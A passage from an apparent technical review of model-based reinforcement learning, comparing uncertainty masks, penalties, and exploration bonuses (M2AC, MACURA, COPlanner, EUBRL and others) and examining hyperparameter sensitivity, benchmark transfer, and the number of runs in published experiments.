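|---|---|---|---|---|
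| 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| 4 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 40 | 1 |

With a limit of 3 at every step, a rule like MACURA's stops the rollout at the first step and stores none of it. Liu's rule flags the first two steps. In a 15-step rollout that is 13% of the states, below the 25% needed to discard it, so the policy trains on all 15 steps, most of which show the robot upright when it has actually fallen over. The 25% threshold is tolerant so that exploratory rollouts are kept, but it also keeps this one. A limit on the running total, like Infoprop's λ₂, still counts the early steps later in the rollout. With a limit of 10, it would end the rollout at the second step.

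None of these rules helps when a rollout starts from a familiar state and small errors build up while every score stays low. Infoprop's running total would grow a little at each step and eventually stop the rollout, but the stopping point would depend more on the number of steps than on the actual error. In a latent model, keeping rollouts short may be the only protection against this kind of error.

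Depth alone is a strong filter. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, imagined 15 steps from 480 real states per run and discarded the fifth of the steps that each score ranked worst. Discarding the deepest steps reduced the average error about as much as using the entropy of the predictions or their own score. When they compared only steps at the same depth, entropy removed almost no error on two of three control tasks, while their score removed up to 23%. Liu's limits deliberately cancel the effect of depth, so Liu's filter depends on how well its score distinguishes between rollouts at the same depth.

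Wen and colleagues' world model learns, as part of its prediction, a score that measures how much training evidence supports a transition. When they replaced the imagined actions in DreamerV3 with random ones, this score rose by 30% to 133% on four tasks, but the disagreement of a small latent ensemble stayed between 0.91 and 1.04 times its normal level. On OC-STORM, a transformer-based model, the disagreement of the same kind of ensemble rose strongly, including a fourfold rise on the walker.

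They also avoid the choice between keeping and dropping a rollout. Each step gets a trust value *τ*ₜ between 0 and 1 (a different quantity from Liu's τ), and the λ-return is unchanged except that λ is multiplied at each step by that step's trust value. Low trust at a step shifts the target from the imagined future toward the critic's estimate. The trust values multiply along the rollout, so if the first two steps have trust 0.5 and 0.75 and all later ones have trust 1, everything after the second step gets only 0.375 of its usual weight. High trust at later steps therefore cannot cancel low trust at earlier ones, as it can under Liu's rule in the example of the tipping robot.

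*ELVIS* (2026) adjusts λ in a similar way, using an ensemble of critics. *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026) cuts off the return, or fades it out, when a measure of density in the latent space changes. Gupta and Lee point out that such a method may improve on a fixed rollout length simply because shorter returns suit the task. Testing this requires a comparison with returns cut at the same average depth without using any score, and the results of Wen and colleagues suggest this baseline would be hard to beat.

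## Masking and exploration of the real environment

A mask accepts a model's predictions mainly where the agent already has real data. The policy determines where the agent collects that data, and the policy has learned mostly from imagined data that the mask accepted. The agent can therefore keep collecting data in the region it has already explored, and the mask by itself does nothing to prevent this. The trusted region grows only if the agent visits states where the model is unreliable.

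### A corridor with an unvisited branch

Suppose every episode starts at a junction in a corridor. On the left is a reward of 1, which the agent has collected many times. On the right is a branch the agent has never entered, with a reward of 10 at its end. The model can only extrapolate the reward in that branch, and its networks' predictions differ, so the uncertainty score is 2 on the right and 0 on the left. The agent takes the direction with the higher value.

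| Rule | Value of the branch if the model guesses 0.5 | Value of the branch if the model guesses 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.5, so the agent goes left | 2.5, so the agent goes right |
| Mask | Whatever the critic extrapolates | Whatever the critic extrapolates |
| Penalty equal to the score | −1.5, left | 0.5, left |
| Bonus equal to the score | 2.5, right | 4.5, right |

Without a mask, the agent finds the reward of 10 only if the model happens to predict a reward above 1. If the prediction is too high, the agent tries to collect the reward and gets real data that corrects the model, but a prediction that is too low can last forever because the agent never checks it. The optimistic errors that cause model exploitation therefore also cause some useful exploration.

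The mask removes both kinds of error. The critic still gives a value for turning right, but it extrapolates that value from other states. If the value is 0.8, the agent stays on the left, and if it is 1.2, the agent tries the right branch. The penalty keeps the agent on the left in both cases, and the bonus sends it right in both.

If the branch actually gave no reward, the bonus would make the agent lose 1 per visit until the model had learned this. As it is, staying on the left loses the agent 9 in every episode for the rest of training. This difference is the argument for optimism in online learning. The argument fails if the branch contains something that can destroy the robot, and it does not apply offline, where the agent cannot enter the branch to find out its reward.

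### Optimism and pessimism about the unknown

Methods that reward an agent for visiting unknown states are much older than uncertainty masks. R-MAX (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) marks every state-action pair as known or unknown. In its model, each unknown pair leads to a fictitious state where the agent receives the highest possible reward forever. The agent computes the best policy in this model and follows it for *T* steps, or until another pair becomes known. A pair becomes known after a fixed number of visits, and the model then uses its observed transition frequencies.

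The agent never has to decide whether to explore. If its policy stays among known pairs, the policy is close to optimal, because the model gave unknown pairs the highest possible value and the policy still avoided them. Otherwise the agent has a good chance of reaching an unknown pair and learning about it, which can happen only a limited number of times. Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that, with high probability, within a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem, the agent's average reward comes close to the best achievable.

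However, the polynomial is large. With *N* states, a horizon of *T* steps, rewards up to *R*_max and a tolerance of ε, the proof requires more than (4*NTR*_max/ε)³ visits to a state-action pair before it counts as known. For five states, ten steps, rewards up to 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this comes to more than 8 billion visits to each pair.

MOReL, the offline method with the HALT state, sorts pairs in the same way but gives unknown ones the lowest reward forever. In the corridor, R-MAX would give the branch the highest possible value and MOReL the lowest, based on the same information about what the agent has seen.

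*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines what a learning algorithm must do for this sorting to be reliable. For each input, the algorithm must either predict the output to within ε or return "I don't know". The probability of any wrong prediction must be at most δ, and the number of "I don't know" responses must be bounded. For example, the paper's bound is about 185 such responses for learning a coin's bias to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

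Their example resembles the corridor. An agent repeatedly chooses among three paths, whose true costs are 12, 13 and 14. The cost of each section of path is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent does not know the weights. It first takes the middle path, which costs 13. Ordinary regression can fit this experience with weights that predict 14 for both of the other paths, so the agent takes the middle path forever. An algorithm that tracks what the data determine can work out that one of the other paths does cost 14. It can also detect that the data do not determine the weight of one feature of the remaining path. If the agent provisionally assumes that this feature costs nothing, it tries the path and finds that it costs 12.

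Li and colleagues describe an algorithm that keeps every hypothesis that fits the data and predicts only when all of them agree. Ensemble disagreement is a rough version of this, using five or seven networks instead of every function that fits. The ensemble lacks the algorithm's guarantee of correct predictions, because its networks can agree and still be wrong.

*Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) describes both uses of epistemic uncertainty, pessimism to reduce overestimation and optimism to direct exploration. Planning in a learned model may lead to very bad actions where the model is inaccurate, but more data from those places would also improve the model most. The method adds up uncertainty along the branches of a search tree, so a distant unknown state can affect the agent's next action.

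The search method was tested on Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent reaches the reward only by moving right at every step. An agent that chooses between two directions at random for 20 steps succeeds in about one episode in a million. The search method solved variants of the task that the same kind of agent was practically unable to solve without it.

### Noise in the agent's real actions

To reach new states, MACURA adds random noise to the actions the agent takes in the real environment. It uses neither an optimistic model nor a bonus. White noise is independent from step to step, whereas pink noise is correlated over time, so a push in one direction tends to last for several steps.

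The difference matters in systems that resist being moved. Suppose a flexible arm loses 10% of its displacement at every step and then gets a push of 1 to the left or right. If the directions are independent, its typical displacement levels off at about 2.3, no matter how many steps the agent takes. If all the pushes go the same way, the displacement approaches 10.

Frauenknecht and colleagues compared actions without noise, with white noise and with pink noise on the five MuJoCo tasks from their main benchmark.

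| Method | No noise | White noise | Pink noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACURA | Best of the noise-free agents on most tasks | Sometimes better than pink noise, but much more variable between runs | Best overall |
| MBPO | Stable, with limited returns | Usually higher final returns but more variable, and divergence in some cases | Faster learning and higher returns, without instability |
| M2AC | Most stable, though weaker than the other methods | Unstable with the noise-free settings | Unstable with the noise-free settings |

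Frauenknecht and colleagues found that M2AC needed one set of hyperparameters for acting without noise and another for acting with it, and each set was unstable in the other condition. The instability may come partly from their own implementation of M2AC. As far as they could tell, the original MBPO code used white noise, but adding it to MBPO in the code library they worked with unexpectedly gave results that ranged from better returns to divergence.

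On Humanoid, removing the noise from MACURA substantially reduced its returns. A threshold that adapts to the model was therefore not enough on that task. The agent also needed varied real data.

White noise sometimes made MBPO diverge, but never MACURA. One likely reason is that noisy actions put unusual states into the real buffer, where rollouts begin. MBPO runs its model from those states for a scheduled number of steps even if the model is inaccurate there, while MACURA can reject the first prediction. If so, a mask makes exploration safer for training, though it does not itself cause exploration. The experiment does not isolate the mask's effect, because MACURA also adjusts its number of updates.

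Noise is still an inefficient way to find unfamiliar states. *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration* (Zheng, Sukhija et al., 2025) studies flexible robots, including a simulated arm whose 12 actuators bend it continuously along its length. Independent random actions tended to cancel out, so the arm stayed near its resting position. The paper's method, SoftAE, plans action sequences that lead to states where an ensemble is uncertain.

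The test set for the learned models contained 17,451 transitions from across the arm's workspace. SoftAE's prediction error was about 4.6 times lower than with random exploration and 14 times lower than with H-UCRL, a model-based method trained on a single reaching task. Testing across the whole workspace favours a method that explores all of it, but SoftAE's model also matched or beat H-UCRL on the tasks H-UCRL had trained for. Random exploration with five times as much data still did much worse than SoftAE on the harder of the two reaching tasks.

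### Cautious in imagination, curious in reality

Exploring everything can waste real steps, since a walking robot has many ways to fall over and learns little about walking from most of them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *COPlanner*, therefore combine uncertainty with reward, and they reverse the sign of the uncertainty between imagined and real experience. Before every action, COPlanner goes through these steps:

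1. The policy proposes *K* candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the model imagines a few further steps under the policy.
3. COPlanner adds up the predicted rewards *r* and the uncertainty scores *u* along each imagined sequence, where *u* is the variance of the ensemble's predictions.
4. The agent takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total:

$$\sum_i r_i-\alpha_c\sum_i u_i\ \text{ in imagined rollouts,}\qquad \sum_i r_i+\alpha_o\sum_i u_i\ \text{ in the real environment}$$

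The MBPO experiments used *K* = 5, five-step sequences, α_c = 2 and α_o = 1.

| Action | Total reward | Total uncertainty | Value in imagination | Value in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| B | 11 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| C | 4 | 5 | −6 | 9 |

The agent takes action A in imagined rollouts and action B in the real environment. It never takes C, the most uncertain action, because C leads to too little reward.

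COPlanner steers rollouts away from uncertain regions but does not discard imagined transitions, so if all five candidate actions lead to such a region, the transitions still enter the model buffer. Its policy's objective includes only the environment's reward, whereas in Liu and colleagues' Dreamer agent, the reward the policy learns from also includes an exploration bonus.

The planner can choose only among actions that the policy proposes. If the policy turns right in the corridor 1% of the time, a set of five candidates will include a right turn only about 5% of the time. The imagined sequences are also short, and their totals include no estimate of value beyond the last step. A reward ten steps down the branch would therefore affect the planner's choice only by changing which actions the policy proposes.

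Wang and colleagues added COPlanner to MBPO and tested it on eight DeepMind Control tasks and four MuJoCo tasks, with eight runs each. Final performance was 16.9% higher than with plain MBPO on the DeepMind Control tasks and 32.8% higher on the MuJoCo tasks, where the agent also needed only about half as many real steps.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPO | 2,845 | 4,221 | 2,311 | 1,706 |
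| MoPAC | 3,174 | 2,894 | 4,383 | 1,085 |
| MEEE | 3,076 | 3,874 | 3,933 | 654 |
| PDML | 3,274 | 4,379 | 4,993 | 5,397 |
| COPlanner with MBPO | 3,360 | 4,595 | 5,268 | 4,834 |

MoPAC plans its imagined rollouts much as COPlanner does but ignores uncertainty. On Ant its score was almost twice MBPO's, so much of COPlanner's gain there may come from planning alone. On Humanoid, MoPAC did worse than MBPO, so the uncertainty terms probably matter more there. MEEE gives uncertain imagined transitions less weight and uses a one-step uncertainty bonus when it acts in the real environment. Its weak result on Humanoid suggests that looking only one step ahead is not enough. PDML, which gives more weight to real data that suit the current policy, beat COPlanner on Humanoid.

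COPlanner raised DreamerV3's performance by 9.6% on eight tasks learned from images and needed less than half as many real steps. It also outperformed a version of DreamerV3 that trains a separate exploration policy on reward plus uncertainty. On Cartpole-swingup-sparse, it scored 788, slightly below plain DreamerV3's 815. Planning increased computing time by 22% on MuJoCo and 37% on the image tasks.

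In ablations on two tasks with MBPO and two with DreamerV3, Wang and colleagues tested versions with only caution or only curiosity.

| Version | Effect compared with the original method |
|---|---|
| Bonus in reality only | Clear improvement on all four tasks |
| Penalty in imagination only | Smaller improvement, with problems on both image tasks |
| Both | Best results |

With only the uncertainty penalty, one COPlanner run on Cartpole-swingup-sparse failed to learn, and learning on Hopper-hop was slower at first. Rewards are rare in the cartpole task, so an agent that avoids uncertain states can easily miss them. Across the four tasks tested, using uncertainty to gather real data helped more than using it to avoid bad imagined data. COPlanner uses its penalty to choose between actions, so the ablation may not apply to a mask that discards transitions.

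Further measurements support the idea that exploration improves the model. On four image tasks, COPlanner's real buffer contained more varied states than DreamerV3's. Wang and colleagues tracked the model's error on two image tasks, where COPlanner's was higher at first, as the agent collected unfamiliar data, and later much lower. On Hopper-hop, two other measures of novelty worked about as well as ensemble disagreement, so the gain did not depend on that measure.

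### Trusting the uncertainty more than the estimate

Adding a bonus to the model's predicted reward has a weakness, since the prediction is least reliable where the bonus is largest. If the model guessed −1.5 for the branch in the corridor, a bonus of 2 would raise its value only to 0.5, and the agent would stay on the left. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, replace the unreliable prediction instead of adding to it:

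$$r_{\text{EUBRL}}=(1-P)\,\hat r+P\,u,\qquad P=\frac{u}{u_{\max}}$$

Here *r̂* is the estimated reward, *u* is the epistemic uncertainty and *u*_max is its largest value. On a first visit, *P* is 1 and the agent ignores *r̂*. If *u*_max is 2, the branch is then worth 2 whether *r̂* is −1.5 or 2.5, so the agent goes right. As data accumulate, *P* falls towards 0 and the agent relies more on *r̂*.

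The rule also reduces the number of visits to a bad branch. Suppose the branch gives no reward and *u* equals 2/√*n* after *n* visits. An additive bonus makes the branch look better than the left side until the agent has visited it four times. Under Ma and Lee's rule the branch is worth *u*²/*u*_max = 2/*n*, which falls to 1 after two visits.

The EUBRL paper proves bounds on the reward lost during learning and on the number of poor decisions. For long enough training and small enough tolerances, both bounds match the best possible up to logarithmic factors. In the experiments, the EUBRL agent kept a probability distribution over possible environments and planned with the average of that distribution. The experiments compared returns after 1,000 steps on two small test environments, averaged over 500 runs.

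| Method | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| Average model, no bonus | 3,078 | 233 |
| R-MAX | 3,090 | 394 |
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |

On Loop, most of the benefit came from having any incentive to explore. On Chain, EUBRL barely beat two earlier methods with additive bonuses, which scored 3,462 and 3,465. Its advantage grew in larger environments, such as LazyChain, a harder version of the corridor. The agent starts in the middle of a chain, loses 1 point for each move and earns a reward only at the ends. If each end is ten moves away, reaching the right end gives a total of 10 after the move penalties, while reaching the left end gives 0, the same as standing still. EUBRL solved LazyChain more reliably than the other methods, even with noisy transitions.

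Ma and Lee also proved that an EUBRL agent that begins with a wrong belief and little uncertainty about it may keep choosing the worse of two options forever. The equivalent for a neural ensemble is a set of networks that agree on a wrong prediction. A mask would not exclude that prediction, and the agent would get no exploration bonus for testing it, so neither use of the score would correct the error. EUBRL has also been limited to environments with small, finite sets of states, and Ma and Lee leave its extension to neural networks for future work.

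### Whether a reward penalty helps or hinders exploration

Researchers disagree about how subtracting uncertainty from imagined rewards affects exploration. Pan and colleagues, who introduced M2AC, write that too large a penalty discourages use of the model and encourages the agent to explore unfamiliar parts of the real environment. Frauenknecht and colleagues, who introduced MACURA, write that the penalty can hinder the growth of the trusted region. In the corridor example, the penalty kept the agent on the left, which supports the second claim, but that example had no mask.

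M2AC subtracts the penalty only from imagined transitions that pass the mask. Real transitions keep their full reward, and the agent collects them with the policy it is training. Suppose the mask rejects every imagined transition in the branch, and the transitions on the left have a score of 0.5 instead of 0. If the penalty equals the score, an agent trained only on imagined data values the left at 0.5 instead of 1. If the critic extrapolates a value of 0.8 for the branch, the agent now goes right. Pan and colleagues' claim can therefore be true when the penalty applies only to familiar transitions.

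But this mechanism is fragile. Real transitions on the left pull the value of going left back towards 1, and a critic that lowers its estimate for the left will probably do the same for similar actions. M2AC can also accept uncertain transitions when the rest of the batch is even more uncertain. Those transitions carry the largest penalties, which push the agent back to the left.

Neither team tested the claim directly. Pan and colleagues compared returns for three penalty sizes but did not measure which states the agents visited. Frauenknecht and colleagues' ablations of MACURA do not include a version with a penalty. The closest evidence is that COPlanner struggled on both image tasks when it used only its penalty on imagined rollouts. That favours Frauenknecht and colleagues' view, though COPlanner's penalty affects which actions the agent imagines, not the rewards it learns from.

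The dispute matters little for M2AC as published, because its penalty is so small that it would rarely change the agent's choice. With larger penalties, the mechanism in the corridor suggests that the agent needs a separate reason to explore. COPlanner did best on its four ablation tasks when its agent had such a reason.

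## How much the results depend on settings and test environments

M2AC's penalty of 0.001 was chosen by comparing three values on one task. Most settings in masking methods were chosen from tests of about this size, and the two teams that worked most closely with M2AC disagree about how sensitive it is to its settings. Even without masks, model-based algorithms often have tens of hyperparameters (settings chosen before training), as Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. These algorithms typically need considerable human expertise to get good results. A mask adds several more hyperparameters, although one reason for using a mask is to avoid tuning the rollout length.

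### Two experiences with M2AC

Pan and colleagues varied M2AC's settings on one task, HalfCheetah with the strongest of their three levels of action noise. They were surprised that the masking rate made little difference. Returns fell only at a rate of 0.9 with long rollouts, where the mask discards just a tenth of each batch and keeps many inaccurate late steps. A rate of 0.25, the average of the decaying schedule they recommend, worked fairly well.

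The results may be this flat partly because M2AC makes 10 policy updates per real step whatever the masking rate. A lower rate does not reduce training, but instead makes the agent draw its batches from fewer and cleaner transitions. If most of the harm comes from a few extreme errors, as one of the paper's reviewers suspected, then rates of 0.25 and 0.5 remove nearly the same harmful errors.

A penalty coefficient α of 0.001 did better than 0 and 0.01, but these values are too far apart to locate the best setting precisely. The best value may also differ between tasks, because the one-versus-rest score depends on how much noise the networks predict. In the earlier three-member example, raising every network's predicted standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.4 would cut the deduction for the outlying network's transition from 0.05 to 0.003. Pan and colleagues compared values of α on a noisy task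 but also used 0.001 on deterministic tasks, where these scores may have been much larger.

The M2AC paper concludes that the method is "not sensitive to its hyper-parameters" and therefore reliable in realistic use. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one robot at one noise level, especially since the noisy HalfCheetah runs lasted only 25,000 steps. The paper's results suggest that sensitivity varies by task. M2AC performed well at every rollout length tested on noisy HalfCheetah, but on noisy Walker2d its returns fell as rollouts got longer. The masking rate might also have mattered more on Walker2d.

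Frauenknecht and colleagues had trouble getting stable results from M2AC when they compared it with MACURA in 2024, even though they put more effort into tuning it than any other method. They used their own version of M2AC, built on mbrl-lib, a public library for model-based reinforcement learning. They left M2AC out of their million-step test on HalfCheetah because keeping it stable for the first 400,000 steps was already difficult.

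M2AC's settings with and without exploration noise differ mainly in how SAC, the underlying agent, controls its randomness. SAC gives the policy a bonus for acting unpredictably, and a number called the temperature sets the size of that bonus. The designer can fix the temperature or let SAC adjust it to keep the policy's randomness near a target. On Ant, M2AC needed a fixed temperature without noise and an adjusted one with noise. On Walker2d and Hopper, it needed the reverse.

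These findings do not directly contradict those of Pan and colleagues, who varied the mask and the penalty but kept the agent the same. Frauenknecht and colleagues had to change the agent's settings, and they report no sweep of the masking rate or of α. Their agent also made 20 updates per real step on Humanoid and Ant and 30 on Walker2d and Hopper, compared with 10 in the original, and frequent updates are a known cause of instability. Their version probably also ended each rollout at the first rejected transition, which Pan and colleagues had found worked worse.

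The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against a reconstruction of M2AC than against the algorithm Pan and colleagues ran. It still matters in practice, because anyone without the original code also has to reconstruct the method. A replication with the original agent settings, on several tasks and for several hundred thousand steps, would show which result holds more generally.

### Tuning a threshold

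MACURA's rollout rule has one setting that the designer tunes for each task, the scaling factor ξ. MBPO's schedule takes up to four numbers per task: the starting and final rollout lengths, and the epochs at which growth begins and ends. The schedules below are from the comparison by Frauenknecht and colleagues, where an epoch is 1,000 real steps.

| Task | MBPO's rollout length | Epochs of growth |
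|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1 to 25 | 20 to 300 |
| Ant | 1 to 25 | 20 to 100 |
| Hopper | 1 to 15 | 20 to 100 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 | No growth |
| Walker2d | 1 | No growth |

MBPO lengthens its rollouts on a fixed schedule, even if a run is going worse than the designer's earlier trials. On Humanoid, for example, rollouts are 13 steps long at epoch 160, however well the model has learned by then. MACURA's threshold depends on the model's scores in the current run, so it can adapt to a bad start.

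But ξ varied a hundredfold between tasks, from 0.3 on Walker2d to 30 on Hopper, with Humanoid at 5 and Ant and HalfCheetah also in between. If the base uncertainty on familiar states were 10 on every task, MACURA would stop a rollout at a score of 3 on Walker2d, 50 on Humanoid and 300 on Hopper. Hopper and Walker2d are similar simulated robots, one with one leg and the other with two, but a designer could not have guessed the value for one from the other.

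Frauenknecht and colleagues swept the threshold ξ on Humanoid with five runs per setting. Learning was stable over a fairly broad middle range and unstable at both ends. The theory predicts instability at high values, because a loose threshold lets the policy exploit model errors. The instability at low values surprised them. They think a strict threshold fills the model buffer with very similar transitions, and the critic overfits after training on them repeatedly. In the Hopper test of Infoprop-Dyna, layer normalisation made learning stable under the strictest filter, which supports this explanation, although that test used a different rollout method.

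They suggest the following way to choose ξ.

1. Train once with ξ = 1, which gave reasonable results on all five tasks.
2. If learning becomes unstable late in training, raise ξ. The model is by then so certain about familiar states that the threshold has become too strict.
3. If learning is unstable early on, the model is probably poor. The designer can check this by replaying recorded trajectories in the model and measuring how far they drift, and can then lower ξ until learning is stable.

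Walker2d was the only task that needed a value below 1. Its dynamics seem hard for the ensemble to learn, and learning was brittle there even with MBPO's one-step rollouts.

Each trial in this procedure uses real experience. A Humanoid run takes 300,000 real steps, so a designer who needs three trials before the final run uses 1.2 million steps in all, but the published learning curve includes only the final 300,000. Tuning MBPO's schedule also takes real steps that its learning curve leaves out, probably more of them because there are more numbers to choose. Comparisons should include tuning steps for any method whose main advantage is using little real data.

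Frauenknecht and colleagues tried replacing the adaptive threshold κ with a constant on Humanoid. Both values they tried, 300 and 150, made learning unstable, which they attribute to model exploitation. The adaptive κ falls during training, so a constant that suits one stage will be too strict or too loose at another.

The claim that MACURA has one setting to tune applies only to its rollout rule. The agent's network widths, randomness target and maximum number of updates per step also differed between tasks, much as they did for MBPO. On the tasks where MBPO with pink noise could compete with MACURA, the mask's advantage is that it needs less tuning.

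Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same quantile for Infoprop-Dyna's stopping rule on every task, but a looser one they tried on Hopper gave more stable learning.

Liu and colleagues, who filter whole rollouts in a latent world model, fixed their two main settings at β = 2 and τ = 0.25 and reported no sweep of either. The choice of β could matter a great deal. If the scores at each step followed a bell curve, the most the filter could discard would depend on β as follows.

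| β | States flagged | Largest share of 15-step rollouts discarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 60% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 8.5% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.5% |

The filter may discard most of its data when β is 1 but discards almost none when β is 3. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, which makes the effect of a given β even harder to predict. Liu and colleagues got gains with the same values on driving, robot control and games, so the settings are not specific to one task. Whether nearby values work as well has not been tested.

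### Searching for settings offline

In the offline setting, the best size for an uncertainty penalty depends on other settings. *MOPO* uses the largest standard deviation that any of its networks predicts as the uncertainty score. Adding networks usually raises this maximum, and therefore the penalty, even if the penalty's coefficient λ stays the same. Longer rollouts also raise the penalty because they reach less familiar states, where the scores are higher. λ may therefore need to be retuned after a change in the number of networks or the rollout length.

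In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu and colleagues compared several uncertainty penalties and studied how each interacts with the number of networks and the rollout length. They then searched all these settings together by Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next settings to try. The search found settings that were very different from the hand-tuned ones in earlier methods and performed much better. In any comparison between masks and penalties, then, a method may lose because its designers tuned it by hand, one setting at a time.

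More recent work still tunes the penalty for each environment. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) tuned its MOPO and MOBILE baselines over 18 combinations of rollout length (1, 5 or 10) and penalty coefficient (six values from 0.1 to 5), and it lists the best combination for each environment. The coefficient multiplies the model's uncertainty in MOPO and the inconsistency between the critic's estimates under different models in MOBILE.

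Tuning the baselines this thoroughly makes the comparison fair, but it also gives them help that a real offline agent would not have. The usual way to find the best of 18 policies is to run them all in the environment, and offline learning is meant for cases where that is too dangerous or expensive. A designer without a simulator would have to pick one combination in advance, and the tuned scores do not show how well that would work.

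### Success on one suite and failure on another

M2AC, MACURA and Infoprop-Dyna all have their main results on robots from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. In *Stealing That Free Lunch* (2025), Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested how far success on Gym carries over to the Control Suite. They found that MBPO and ALM, both Dyna-style methods, consistently beat the model-free algorithms they build on in six Gym tasks. But MBPO did no better than an untrained policy on seven Control Suite tasks, and ALM also failed there, even though the two suites use the same physics engine and similar robots.

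Correcting overestimated values, the network's loss of the ability to learn, the model's inaccuracy and the hyperparameters did not fix MBPO's failures. On the tasks where MBPO failed, adding any amount of imagined data to training made SAC's performance collapse. SAC without a model beat MBPO on most of the Control Suite, with much less computing time.

In a follow-up, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced the failures to the learned model. They trained SAC on humanoid-stand, in which a simulated humanoid has to stand up, and recorded its transitions. They then fed these to MBPO's ensemble a few at a time, as if the agent were collecting them, so that they could study the model without a failing policy spoiling the data. The model predicted rewards near zero, and because it generated 95% of the critic's training data, the critic learned values that were far too low.

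They attribute the bad reward predictions to scale. Rewards in the Control Suite lie between 0 and 1, while changes in a robot's state can be much larger. With a plain squared-error loss, predicting a change of 10 as 9 adds 1 to the loss, while predicting a reward of 0.5 as 0 adds only 0.25. Small improvements in the state predictions therefore reduce the loss more than learning the reward does. MBPO's loss divides each error by a learned variance, which should partly correct for this, but evidently did not correct enough. Rescaling the targets brought the reward error close to zero on the recorded data.

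Another fault was that MBPO predicts the change in state instead of the next state. On humanoid-stand, this made the networks predict much larger variances. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested every combination of the two fixes on the seven failing tasks, with three runs each.

| Model predicts | Targets not rescaled | Targets rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Change in state | Close to random | Modest gains, returns still low |
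| Next state | Close to random | Strong and stable on five of seven tasks |

With both changes, MBPO beat SAC on the five humanoid and quadruped tasks and still performed strongly on all six Gym tasks. A designer who tested the changes one at a time, as researchers do in most ablations, would probably have rejected predicting the next state directly.

M2AC and MACURA failed on humanoid-stand for the same reason as MBPO and recovered with the same repairs. Their masks could do little to help because both scores measure disagreement among the networks, and the networks agree when they all predict rewards near zero. MACURA's score compares only the predicted next states, so errors in the reward do not affect it. M2AC's penalty made the problem slightly worse by lowering rewards that were already too low.

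The larger variances may have weakened MACURA's filter further. Its pairwise score measures disagreement relative to the predicted noise, so the same disagreement gets a lower score when the networks predict more noise.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested MACURA on humanoid-stand with ξ = 5, the value for Gym's Humanoid, and did not try to tune it. A much smaller ξ would have rejected more of the harmful data. But they had found earlier that any amount of imagined data caused a collapse on such tasks, so the threshold would have had to reject nearly all of it, making the agent almost model-free. The test is weaker evidence about other tasks, because they tested the masked methods only on humanoid-stand and only with one-step rollouts.

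MACURA and Infoprop-Dyna set their thresholds from the agent's own data, which assumes that the model is accurate on data like those in the real buffer. This assumption failed on humanoid-stand, where the unrepaired model was wrong even about the real buffer. A threshold based on the model's predictions on that buffer uses a faulty model's usual behaviour as the standard for certainty.

The repaired MBPO still failed to match SAC on hopper-stand and hopper-hop. The Control Suite's Hopper has a touch sensor whose reading jumps when the foot meets the ground. Removing that sensor from the observations let the repaired method match SAC on hopper-stand but not on hopper-hop. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil suspect the problem is the networks' bell-curve output, which has a single peak and cannot represent a reading that is either off or on. Every member of the ensemble has this limitation, so disagreement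 between them may miss this error too. WIMLE's model can represent separate outcomes, but its tests do not show whether that would solve these tasks.

Results can differ even between tasks with the same name. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil cite *Can We Hop in General?* (2024), which compared implementations of the Hopper robot from different benchmarks. SAC, MBPO, ALM and a method for learning skills without rewards each succeeded on some versions and failed on others. The ranking of model-free methods also depends on the benchmark. MR.Q, which Barkley and Fridovich-Keil describe as the strongest method overall across continuous-control benchmarks, does worse than the older TD7 in Gym.

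A good result in Gym is evidence that a mask removes the occasional errors of a model that has already learned the task reasonably well, but it is weak evidence about tasks where the model is systematically wrong. Two related methods have done well in a wider range of environments. COPlanner improved on MBPO in both Gym and the Control Suite, and WIMLE did well on the hardest Control Suite tasks and on simulated muscles and humanoids. However, these methods choose between imagined actions or weight the data, rather than discarding imagined transitions as M2AC and MACURA do. Among the masks for physical states, M2AC and MACURA have one published Control Suite test each, and both failed it until Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repaired the model.

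### How many runs, and against which baseline

Reinforcement learning results vary a lot from run to run because random starting weights and random actions change what the agent finds early in training. The MACURA experiments had five runs each and M2AC's had seven or ten, although a reviewer of M2AC asked for at least 30. The table shows how the number of runs affects what can be learned about a mean return, assuming returns follow a bell curve, and about a method that fails in one run out of five.

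| Runs | 95% interval around the mean, in standard deviations | Chance of seeing no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±1.24 | 33% |
| 7 | ±0.92 | 21% |
| 10 | ±0.72 | 11% |
| 30 | ±0.37 | 0.1% |

With five runs, a comparison can reliably detect only large differences between methods. The evidence for stability is even weaker. MACURA never diverged with white noise in its five runs per task, but a method that diverges in a fifth of its runs on a given task would still have about a one-in-three chance of completing five runs without diverging. The absence of failures across several tasks is stronger evidence, provided that the risk is similar on each. Small samples are less of a problem for large effects, such as MBPO learning almost nothing on noisy Walker2d while M2AC learned.

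The papers also draw their uncertainty bands differently. The M2AC paper shows one standard deviation, which measures the spread of the runs. The MACURA paper shows a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which, unlike the standard deviation, shrinks as more runs are added. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil plot interquartile means with 95% intervals over six runs in their main comparisons, but some of their diagnostic plots show a single run. Comparing the width of the bands across these papers can therefore mislead readers about which method is more stable.

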